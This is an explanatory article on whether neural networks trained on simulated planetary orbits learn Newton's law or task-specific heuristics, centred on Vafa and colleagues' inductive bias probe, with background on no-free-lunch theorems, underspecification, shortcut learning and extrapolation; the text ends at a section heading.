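# Task-specific heuristics and general laws in neural networks: what models trained on planetary orbits learn

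## Predicting an orbit and knowing the law of gravity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network trained on records of planetary motion can learn to predict a planet's next position with hardly any error. Astronomers have made such predictions for centuries, and since Isaac Newton they have been able to derive them from a general law, a compact rule that holds across all cases in a domain and that people can reuse for new questions. Accurate predictions alone do not show whether a network contains such a law or only a heuristic, a shortcut that gives right answers on the network's training task and data but not in general.

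In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 on systems held back from training (R² is the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect). They then trained the same network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best summarised them made no physical sense.

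This is odd, because computing an orbit from Newton's law includes computing the force. Either the network predicted the positions some other way, or it computed something like a force and the extra training failed to get the network to output it.

### How a network takes in an orbit

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are drawn from a finite vocabulary. In a language model, each token is a word or part of one. At each position, the transformer computes an output from the token there and the ones before it, using a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token counts. To turn orbits into tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU; one AU is the mean distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 intervals, each about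 0.014 AU wide. Each interval is one token, so a planet's path becomes a long sequence of tokens.

Training then works as it does for text. In next-token prediction, the transformer receives the sequence so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the true one more probable. Pretraining is a long round of this on a large general task. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained network on a small new task, such as outputting forces. The "foundation model" in the paper's title is a model that is pretrained once and then fine-tuned for many tasks.

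### Kepler's laws and Newton's

Johannes Kepler published two laws of planetary motion in 1609 and a third in 1619. NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws* gives them in modern terms. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves fastest when it is nearest the sun. The square of a planet's period, p, is proportional to the cube of its semi-major axis, a, which is half the ellipse's longest diameter. With p in years and a in astronomical units (AU), the third law is p² = a³. Saturn takes 10,759 days, or about 29.5 years, to orbit the sun, so its semi-major axis is about 9.5 AU.

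These laws are enough to predict with. Fit an ellipse to the past sightings of a planet, and the area law gives its place on the ellipse at any later date, by way of what astronomers call Kepler's equation:

M = E − e sin E

Here e is the eccentricity, which measures how flat the ellipse is. M is the time since the planet's closest approach to the sun, written as an angle that grows steadily by one full turn per period, and E is a second angle, which determines the planet's position. The calculation doesn't involve any forces. Vafa and colleagues generated their training orbits by drawing random starting conditions and solving this equation. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. So Newton's laws and Kepler's predict the same orbits for every case in the training data.

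Newton began from forces. His second law, in the form that schools now teach, is F = ma: the force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. His law of gravitation gives the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

with G a constant of nature and the pull acting along the line between them. Combine the two for a planet and a much heavier sun of mass M, and the planet's own mass cancels:

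acceleration = −GM **r** / |**r**|³

where **r** is the arrow from the sun to the planet and |**r**| its length. (The cube does not contradict the inverse square. One of the three factors only turns the arrow into a pure direction.)

Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses from this equation, but only for bodies that move slowly enough. A body at or above a certain speed follows a parabola or a hyperbola and never comes back. According to Saylor Academy, which publishes free online courses, the simple case requires that a small mass orbit a much larger one, with no other masses close enough to matter. Kepler's laws and Newton's agree for bound orbits that meet these conditions.

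Newton's account still works when those conditions fail, for example when a planet gets a push or a second body also attracts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton applied his second law to both instantaneous impulses and continuous forces. The American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* explains that the pulls of separate bodies add as vectors. In general, no explicit formula gives the resulting paths, so a computer has to calculate them step by step. Newton concluded that, because the sun and planets all pull on each other, no planet moves exactly in an ellipse or repeats an orbit exactly.

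Kepler's laws also don't give the force on a planet or the mass of a star. Newton's version of the third law includes the masses, and NASA describes how astronomers use it to calculate the masses of distant moons, stars and black holes from the orbits around them. *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an MIT news article on the work of Vafa and colleagues, adds the flight of a cannonball and the moon's pull on the tides as examples of what Kepler's laws don't cover.

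### One step by both methods

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that lean toward one of two ways of predicting an orbit, which they call Keplerian and Newtonian. A Keplerian model fits an ellipse to the whole past path and continues the curve. A Newtonian model computes the force from the latest positions and uses it to work out where the planet will go. A single step shows how close their predictions are. This example uses units in which GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations, with a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1. For the Earth, this step would be about 11.6 days. The last two recorded positions are (0.98007, −0.19867) and (1, 0).

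The Newtonian calculation starts by ignoring the sun. With no force on it, the planet would repeat its last displacement, which was (0.01993, 0.19867), and arrive at (1.01993, 0.19867). Gravity pulls it inwards from there. At distance 1 the acceleration is 1, and over one step it shifts the planet by (0.2)² × 1 = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.97993, 0.19867). As a formula:

**r**(next) = 2**r**(now) − **r**(before) − (0.2)² **r**(now) / |**r**(now)|³

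This is close to how Newton thought of it. In his *Principia*, he measured a change in motion by the distance between where a body would have been if undisturbed and where it actually was. The equation F = ma does not appear in the book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The Keplerian calculation is shorter. The past positions lie on a circle of radius 1 around the sun, and the planet moves 0.2 radians along it per step. Its next position is therefore another 0.2 radians along the circle, at (0.98007, 0.19867).

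The two answers differ by 0.00013. If the radius is 1 AU, that is about a hundredth of the width of the intervals Vafa and colleagues used, and both answers fall in the same interval and become the same token. The circle gives the exact answer here. Newton's rule is slightly off because it treats the force as constant over a step, and halving the step would make the gap sixteen times smaller. Michigan State University teaches an equivalent recipe as the "leapfrog method", and in its worked example of an elongated orbit, the computed path gradually drifts away from a closed curve. On ordinary orbits with steps of this size, judging by accuracy alone would therefore favour the method that doesn't use force.

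Now keep the same two positions and disturb the planet as it passes (1, 0).

| What happens at (1, 0) | Newton's rule | Continuing the circle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.97993, 0.19867) | (0.98007, 0.19867) | 0.00013 |
| A body with a tenth of the sun's mass is at (1.5, 0), the sun held in place | (0.99593, 0.19867) | (0.98007, 0.19867) | 0.016 |
| A forward push raises the speed from 1 to 1.5 | (0.97993, 0.29867) | (0.98007, 0.19867) | 0.10 |

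Newton's rule can account for the passing body by adding its pull to the sun's, and for the push by adding the extra speed times the length of the step. The fitted circle cannot use either piece of information. After the push, refitting an ellipse would not work either, because the planet moves at 1.5, above the escape speed at this distance (√2, about 1.41), and so follows a hyperbola. Newton's rule soon no longer needs information about the push, because the next two positions already reflect its effect.

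Astronomers before Newton faced much the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1680 Newton knew of seven methods for calculating planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, and only two used Kepler's area law. All seven used an ellipse, but observations of the planets gave little support for that choice. Mercury's orbit is only 2 per cent narrower than it is long, and Mars's only 0.4 per cent. For the other known planets, nobody could have detected the difference between an ellipse and an off-centre circle.

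### Four things a network might have

The step above used a planet's last two positions because one position does not give the velocity. The state of an orbiting system consists of its positions, velocities and masses, which together determine what happens next. A world model here means a mapping from observations to that state, plus the rules for how the state changes. A transformer that receives only a sequence of coordinates would have to infer the velocities from it, along with whatever it can about the masses.

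For one planet and one sun, Keplerian and Newtonian models need the same information. The position and velocity of a planet in a plane are four numbers. If GM is known, one can calculate from them the size, flattening and orientation of the planet's ellipse and its place on the curve. Given the direction of travel, one can also calculate the position and velocity from the ellipse and the planet's place on it. The models differ in the rule they apply and in how many situations that rule holds for.

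A network that predicts orbits almost perfectly could be doing so in any of four ways. It could store a table of cases, match the start of a new orbit to the nearest one from training, and copy what came next. It could use a collection of heuristics, each good for some orbits. "Turn through the same angle as last time" works for circles. "Repeat the last displacement" leaves out gravity, but for a planet as far out as Neptune, at 30 AU, its error over a week is only about 0.00002 AU, far less than the width of a token. The network could also have learned Kepler's compact geometric rule for bound orbits, or Newton's general dynamical law.

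The four differ in how well they predict unfamiliar cases. The stored table fails on an orbit unlike any in training. A collection of heuristics fails when none of its rules fits or when the wrong one is applied. Kepler's rule works for any ellipse, even one unlike those in the training data, but fails for the push and the passing body. In practice the distinctions are not sharp, since a large enough set of heuristics could cover most ellipses and a real network may well mix several of the four.

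Kepler's ellipse is a general rule rather than a trick, because it describes the orbit of every planet around every star, so long as the orbit is bound and nothing else interferes. A network that learned it would have found real structure in the data but would still have no basis for calculating a force. Newton's law is also limited, and physicists now treat it as a limiting case of Einstein's general relativity that is a very good approximation in some circumstances. Whether something counts as a heuristic or a law therefore depends partly on its kind (a curve for the whole path, or a rule for how motion changes from moment to moment) and partly on the range of questions it is meant to answer. Keyon Vafa made the same comparison when he spoke to MIT about predicting orbits. He said that Kepler's and Newton's models "worked essentially the same way on that task", and that Newton added ideas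 that carried over to new tasks.

Researchers cannot tell the four apart by their accuracy on ordinary orbits, so they have turned to other evidence, and three ideas recur in this work. The first is inductive bias, a learner's tendency towards certain kinds of function when limited data leave several possible. For example, a short arc of an orbit, measured with a little error, fits a circle, a long ellipse and a parabola about equally well. A learner that regularly continues such arcs as circles has a bias towards circles. Vafa and colleagues test for inductive bias by fine-tuning a network on very little data and observing how it extrapolates.

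A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as the force on the planet, from a network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs. The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights fitted to match the quantity. If the match is also close on new examples, the quantity can be read off the activations.

Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula, built from simple parts such as sums, products, powers and sines, that fits a given set of numbers. It should recover m₁m₂/r² when given the correct forces along with the masses and distances. If the forces come from a network, it finds the short formula that best fits the network's outputs, which need not resemble the computation that produced them.

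## Why accurate prediction does not require the law

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of observations. For example, two smooth curves can pass through all of a planet's recorded positions and then diverge. Which curve is right cannot be determined from those positions alone. Among the functions that fit the data, the one a neural network learns depends on the network's design, its starting parameters and the way training adjusts them.

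### Many functions fit the same data

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave this problem its best-known formal version, one of the "no-free-lunch theorems". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules, because a rule needs an answer for each of seven possible pasts (one before the first morning, two before the second, four before the third). Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, so "same as yesterday" does no better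 than "the opposite of yesterday".

The general no-free-lunch theorem rests on three premises. It counts only cases outside the training data, scores each prediction as simply right or wrong, and gives every possible truth equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the last premise, which they regard as an assumption that learning is impossible. If every continuation is equally likely, the past carries no information about the future, and nobody thinks this is true of planets. Their objection does not affect the weaker claim that no learner working from data alone does well in every possible world. Every such learner has an inductive bias, and according to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), it generalises better the more closely that bias matches the truths that actually occur. Vafa and colleagues built their test on this idea. A network that predicts orbits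 well must have a bias that suits orbit prediction, but it need not have a bias towards Newton's forces.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same source. These predictors may behave very differently on other data, and the procedure does not distinguish between them.

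D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β and D separately. An epidemic with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 1.2 and D = 1 both grow at 0.2 per day, so infections double every three and a half days. But the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and 1.5 per cent at the peak of the second. When they fitted such a model to simulated early data, they found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program started.

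The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic variants, choosing different members from groups of variants that people tend to inherit together. All were about equally accurate for new British subjects, but their accuracy varied far more for non-British subjects, and a predictor's rank on the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank on the second (0.135). They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order the training. The classifiers' accuracy on the standard test images was 75.9 per cent, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points, but under changed conditions it depended substantially on the random numbers.

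The candidates in these examples may well include a good predictor, just as the networks that predict orbits almost perfectly would include one that computes them from Newton's law.

### Training rewards whatever suffices

Some of the candidate rules are also easier to learn than others. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have classified them correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and it learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

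Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position, although people would call shape the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, since each one would have confirmed the position rule. But Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used this shortcut.

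For transformers there is a more exact result. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems with a finite number of states, in which each input changes the state by a fixed rule:

new state = δ(old state, input)

A light switch, for example, is either on or off, and each input either toggles it or does nothing. The obvious way to find its state after T inputs is to apply the rule T times in order. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than T, so it cannot use a separate layer for each step.

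A transformer can work out a system's final state without processing the inputs one at a time. It can combine neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so eight inputs take three rounds and a thousand take ten. With an on-off switch, for example, two toggles combine into no change. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state system exactly in this way, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a large class of systems, which they call solvable, the number of layers need not grow with the number of inputs. One layer is enough for the switch, because attention can count the toggles and the rest of the layer can work out whether the count is even or odd.

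These are proofs that such solutions exist, so Liu, Ash and colleagues also trained transformers on 19 systems to see whether ordinary training finds them. With 100 inputs and at most 16 layers, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences for every system. In training, each input to the switch was a toggle with probability one half, so the number of toggles in 100 inputs was almost always between 35 and 65. The transformers' accuracy fell when toggles became rarer or more common, while a recurrent network, which updates its state one input at a time, stayed at 100 per cent. The transformers had probably learned to count toggles and, in effect, look up whether the count was even, which fails for counts that hardly ever came up in training.

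"Shortcut" here means a computation with far fewer layers than the process it reproduces has steps, which is how Liu, Ash and colleagues use the word. Such a computation can be correct for every possible input. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a heuristic, and the computation becomes a shortcut in that sense when a network learns it only for the cases that training covered.

An orbit has a continuous range of states, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but a network could save work in a similar way. In half of Vafa and colleagues' training sequences, the recorded positions were six months apart, which is half an orbit for the Earth. A network that used Newton's rule in steps of 11.6 days, as in the earlier worked example, would need about 16 consecutive steps to get from one recorded position to the next, whereas with an ellipse it could calculate the next position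 directly. The ellipse may therefore be easier for a network with few layers to learn, although nobody has proved this.

### What an orbit cannot reveal

The data are compatible with the law but also with other rules, so they don't single out the law. Sometimes they don't even contain enough information to determine the force on a planet.

The planet's mass, m, cancels from its equation of motion because it multiplies both the acceleration and the gravitational pull. The acceleration depends only on the planet's position and on GM, where M is the mass of the star. A planet as heavy as the Earth and one a hundred times heavier follow the same path if they start from the same place with the same velocity.

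The path does fix the product GM. On a circular orbit of radius a and period T, the planet's speed is 2πa/T, and its acceleration towards the star is the square of the speed divided by a, or 4π²a/T². This must equal GM/a², so

T² = 4π²a³ / GM

The formula also holds for ellipses, with a as the semi-major axis, so the size and period of an orbit determine GM, and GM determines the acceleration at every point. For the Earth, a = 1 AU and T = 1 year, so GM is 4π², or about 39.5 in these units, and the acceleration is about 39.5 AU per year per year. The force is the acceleration times the planet's mass, m. A planet a hundred times heavier than the Earth would follow the same path under a hundred times the force, so the path does not determine the force. It does not determine G and M separately either, since doubling one and halving the other leaves GM unchanged.

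This derivation assumes that the planet is light enough for the star to stay still. The star actually moves a little, and the exact formula has M + m in place of M. A planet as heavy as Jupiter, with about a thousandth of the sun's mass, would have a period about 0.05 per cent shorter than a very light planet on an orbit of the same size. Planets' masses can also be inferred if they pull noticeably on one another. Without such effects, no learner can work out the force from the path, however good its inductive bias. A network might still guess a planet's mass if heavy planets in its training data tended to have certain kinds of orbit, but this would be a heuristic, and it would fail on data without that tendency. This limit affects the test by Vafa and colleagues, because the force they asked for depends on the planet's mass.

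### Beyond the training range

Even a network that was trained on the right quantity and fits it closely may be wrong at distances outside its training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied feedforward networks, which pass numbers through successive layers without attention. These networks were built from ReLUs, a very common unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs therefore computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Where there are many kinks, the pieces can follow a curve closely, but beyond the last kink the function continues as a single straight line.

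Xu and colleagues proved that along any line leading away from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant. The proof covers two-layer networks trained on squared error, in the idealised case of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In their experiments, the outputs of ordinary networks of various depths and widths also became almost perfectly linear soon after the inputs left the range of the training data.

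Suppose such a network has learned the strength of gravity, 1/r², for distances up to r = 2, and extrapolates beyond that along the tangent. At r = 2, the curve has the value 0.25 and the slope −2/r³ = −0.25.

| Distance r | True value, 1/r² | Tangent from r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −1.75 |

Beyond r = 3 the predicted attraction turns into repulsion, and at r = 10 the repulsion is 175 times as strong as the true attraction. The theorem does not imply that the final slope matches the tangent's, so a real network might do better or worse. But no straight line can follow a curve that keeps falling and never reaches zero. Any line that slopes downward eventually predicts repulsion, and a flat line at 0.25 would predict four times the true attraction at r = 4.

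A designer who knows what kind of law to expect can help a network extrapolate by supplying part of that law. One way is to give the network the logarithm of r and train it to output the logarithm of the force. Because log(1/r²) = −2 log r, the function to learn is then a straight line, and continuing it to r = 4 gives a force of exactly 0.0625. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised networks learn straight-line functions correctly everywhere, provided that the training data extend in every direction from the origin (here, to distances both above and below 1). They also found that building suitable non-linear steps into a network or its inputs helped on harder tasks, including predicting the motion of several bodies under gravity.

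It is less clear how much of this applies to transformers. They contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size, and *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that a single such step keeps the output of an infinitely wide network within finite bounds. A transformer's output is therefore unlikely to keep growing in a straight line outside the training data. It could still be wrong, because far from the data it depends on the network's design rather than on gravity. Extrapolation cannot explain failures at distances that training covered, so the other arguments are needed for those.

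### Reasons to expect a law anyway

None of this makes it impossible for a network to learn a law, and there is a serious case that training should favour one. Part of it comes from data compression. Suppose someone has to send a long list of planetary positions in as few bits as possible. They could send a predictor first, and after it only the information needed to correct the predictor's errors. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use this scheme to put a limit on the length of the shortest possible description of the data. Leaving out small terms, it is

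total length ≤ length of the corrections + length of the predictor

The sender has to send the predictor only once. A stored table has to grow with every new orbit but a formula stays the same length, so with enough data, a compact rule that predicts well gives the shorter message.

Goldblum and colleagues also use compression to answer the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem gives every possible dataset equal weight, and nearly all possible datasets have no pattern in them. Fewer than one string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data do have patterns, and neural networks seem to be biased toward simple ones. They found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave far higher probability to number sequences that come from short formulas. Even untrained language models with random parameters gave such sequences higher probability.

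The argument does rule out the crudest alternative to a law, that the network simply stored its training data. Vafa and colleagues' training data contained 20 billion tokens. Each token was a choice among 7,000 intervals, which takes about 12.8 bits to record, so writing them out one by one would fill about 32 gigabytes. The network's 109 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take up less than half a gigabyte.

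Compression helps much less in choosing between Kepler's laws and Newton's. Kepler's laws are also short, and Newton's law gives a shorter description only when the data include enough cases that Kepler's laws don't cover and that would otherwise need separate rules. Training also reduces prediction error rather than searching for the shortest description, and a formula that is short on paper may be hard to build from a transformer's layers. Goldblum and colleagues measured a real bias toward simplicity, but that bias is far from guaranteeing that a network will find the law a physicist would write down.

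Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach goals, must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it is competent at enough multi-step goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe it fully and reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states under each action stay fixed. The agent must have at least two actions. For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

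Under these conditions one can work out from the agent's choices alone the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. The method is to offer the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that", where the two parts are incompatible. Because the agent is competent, its first move carries information about which part is more achievable, and a series of such choices narrows down P. The error is at most

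√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0) and a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51, and at most 0.01 when n = 5,001. So the longer the chains of sub-goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

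An orbit predictor takes no actions and has no goals, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also requires the agent to see its whole environment, which would exclude an orbit whose velocities and masses are hidden. However, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion when the agent sees only part of its environment.

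The theorem yields a "world model", but that term has no settled meaning, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it for any sufficiently accurate approximation of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A network that predicts a planet's next position almost perfectly has something close to that, whether it uses Newton's law, Kepler's or a large collection of heuristics. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A complete model of that environment is a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and because the environment was random, no short formula need connect them. Newton's law does connect the entries in the corresponding table for planets, and it also supplies the entries for states absent from the training examples.

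## The orbital experiment: a transformer fine-tuned to predict forces

Theory does not settle which rule a network learns from orbits, so Vafa and colleagues tested their pretrained transformer by fine-tuning copies of it on small new tasks. They reasoned that if the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should generalize from a small dataset much as a model given the true state of each solar system would. The inductive bias probe tests this with a hundred artificial tasks whose answers depend on the state, and the force tests use a real task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet.

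### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence describes a different simulated solar system with a single star. Vafa and colleagues drew the properties of each system at random:

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Number of planets | 1 to 10, all equally likely |
| Semi-major axis | 0.3 to 42 AU, uniform |
| Eccentricity | modelled on known exoplanets, about 0.22 on average |
| Mass of each planet | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ of the sun's, uniform on a logarithmic scale |
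| Mass of the star | 0.5 to 5 times the sun's, uniform |

On this scale, the Earth's mass is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and Jupiter's about 10⁻³.

Each sequence lists 1,000 positions, and each position has one token for x and one for y, so ten million sequences contain 20 billion tokens. A sequence gives every planet's position at the first moment, then every planet's position one time step later, and so on. The time step is one week in half of the sequences and six months in the other half, and a special token at the start indicates which.

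Because the planets share the 1,000 positions, many sequences cover only a small part of an orbit. In a system of five planets, each planet appears about 200 times. A planet at 21 AU, the middle of the range, takes about 96 years to orbit a star like the sun. With weekly steps, its 200 positions cover less than four years, or 4 per cent of the orbit. With six-month steps, they cover slightly more than one orbit. The network therefore had to learn both to extend short arcs and to make long jumps around an ellipse.

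The simulations leave out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet in a ten-planet system follows its own ellipse. But the planets orbit the same star, so one planet's orbit carries information about GM for all of them.

Liu and colleagues, who later analysed the trained network, report that the sun is at the origin and that the network represents each of the 7,000 intervals of a coordinate by its own list of 768 adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the network has to learn from the data which intervals are next to each other. Liu and colleagues suspected that having to learn this caused part of the trouble.

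### Near-perfect predictions

The transformer has 12 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Vafa and colleagues trained it on eight H100 processors for 25 passes through the data. They also tried training it on continuous coordinates to reduce the squared error, but the version with tokens worked better.

To test the network's predictions, the researchers had it continue 200 orbits that were not in the training data, feeding each prediction back in as input for the next. They compared its mean squared error with those of two simple methods, one that predicts a planet's average position over its orbit and one that predicts its most recent position.

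| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | 7.5 × 10⁻² | 5.5 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ |
| Most recent position | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The paper describes this test inconsistently. In the text, the network receives the first 50 steps and predicts 1, 5 and 10 steps ahead. In the table and its caption, it predicts 1, 5 and 100 steps ahead from position 500.

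The paper does not state the units of the errors either, but they are very unlikely to be square AU. The error of the "most recent position" method depends on how far planets move in one step. In square AU, it would correspond to about 0.01 AU, but the planet at 21 AU moves about 0.03 AU in a week and 0.7 AU in six months. A scale on which the coordinates run from −1 to 1 would fit better. The transformer's typical error one step ahead would then be about 0.007 AU, half the width of an interval and close to the best that the tokens allow.

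The R² of more than 0.9999 is only modestly impressive, because high values are easy to reach on orbits. Judging by the table, always repeating the most recent position would give an R² of about 0.998 one step ahead. The squared errors separate the methods more clearly. The transformer's error is about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

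The error grows over those 100 steps to about 2,000 times its value at one step. The reported uncertainty at 100 steps is nearly as large as the error itself, so a few badly predicted orbits may account for much of the error. Vafa and colleagues had also trained a network on six-month steps alone, with a tenth as many tokens, and its error at 100 steps was less than four times its error at one step.

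### How the inductive bias probe works

A world model should carry over to many tasks, as Vafa (2025) wrote in a thread on X, so the inductive bias probe tests the pretrained network on new tasks.

In the paper's terms, a foundation model is a learning procedure that takes a dataset D and returns a function m̂_D, which predicts an output for any input. Here the procedure is to fine-tune the pretrained network on D. The world model under test is a mapping φ that assigns a state φ(x) to each input x. A dataset is consistent with the world model if its outputs depend only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g.

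The probe fine-tunes the same pretrained network separately on many small datasets and compares the resulting predictions for pairs of inputs. It does not measure accuracy, because many functions of the state fit a small dataset and no single extrapolation is correct.

The simplest case has a finite number of states and outputs that are either 0 or 1. Vafa and colleagues define two scores for it. The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, is the probability that two inputs in the same state receive the same prediction:

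R-IB = P( m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, is the probability that two inputs in different states receive different predictions:

D-IB = 1 − P( m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The light switch from the previous section can serve as an example. The switch starts in the off position, and the inputs are sequences of zero, one, two or three toggles. Zero or two toggles leave it off, and one or three leave it on, so the four inputs lead to two states. Each state can be assigned an output of 0 or 1, which gives four possible datasets. The table shows what three imaginary networks might predict for the four inputs after fine-tuning on each dataset.

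| Toggles | State | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | off | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | on | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | on | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| **R-IB** | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **D-IB** | | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Network A's predictions depend only on whether the switch is on. Its D-IB is 0.5, the expected value for a network that follows the state perfectly, because two of the four datasets give both states the same output. (Vafa and colleagues' published scores use a scale on which 1 is perfect.) Network B gives every input the same answer, so it has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, which is why the probe needs both scores. Network C groups the inputs by whether they contain few or many toggles, so it separates inputs with the same state and merges inputs with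 different states.

Vafa and colleagues used this version of the probe on the board game Othello and on a marker moving along a line, and found weak inductive biases there too, except on short lines.

### From two states to a continuous range

Two moments in two different solar systems almost never have exactly the same state. For orbits, the probe therefore asks how similar the predictions are and compares the answer with how similar they ought to be. The measure of similarity is called extrapolative predictability:

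Î(x, x′) = − min over h of the average, over datasets D, of ℓ( h(m̂_D(x)), m̂_D(x′) )

The function h converts the prediction for x into a guess at the prediction for x′, and ℓ measures how wrong the guess is. In the orbital experiment, h left the prediction unchanged and ℓ was the squared error. Extrapolative predictability was therefore the negative of the mean squared difference between the two predictions, so its highest possible value was zero.

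Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an oracle, which learns from the same small datasets but is given the true state of each input and fits a simple function of that state. They used two kinds of oracle, one that fits a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and one that is a very small neural network, and found similar results with both.

For example, two inputs might have nearly the same state. After learning from each of three datasets, the oracle might predict 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5 for the first input and 0.3, −0.9 and 0.5 for the second. The mean squared difference is 0.007, so the predictability is −0.007. The fine-tuned network might instead predict 0.1, −0.8 and 0.6 for the first input and 1.0, 0.4 and −0.3 for the second. Its predictability would then be −1.02, because its predictions for the two inputs differ widely even though their states are nearly the same.

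The last step is to do this for many pairs of inputs. The probe sorts the pairs into groups by the oracle's value, I*(x, x′), and averages the network's value in each group:

IB(s₁, s₂) = average of Î(x, x′) over pairs with s₁ ≤ I*(x, x′) ≤ s₂

This result is like a weather forecaster's calibration curve. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 70 per cent of those days. Similarly, the network's predictions for a pair should be as similar as the oracle rates the pair to be. On a plot of the network's values against the oracle's, perfect agreement is a 45-degree line.

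### The probe applied to orbits

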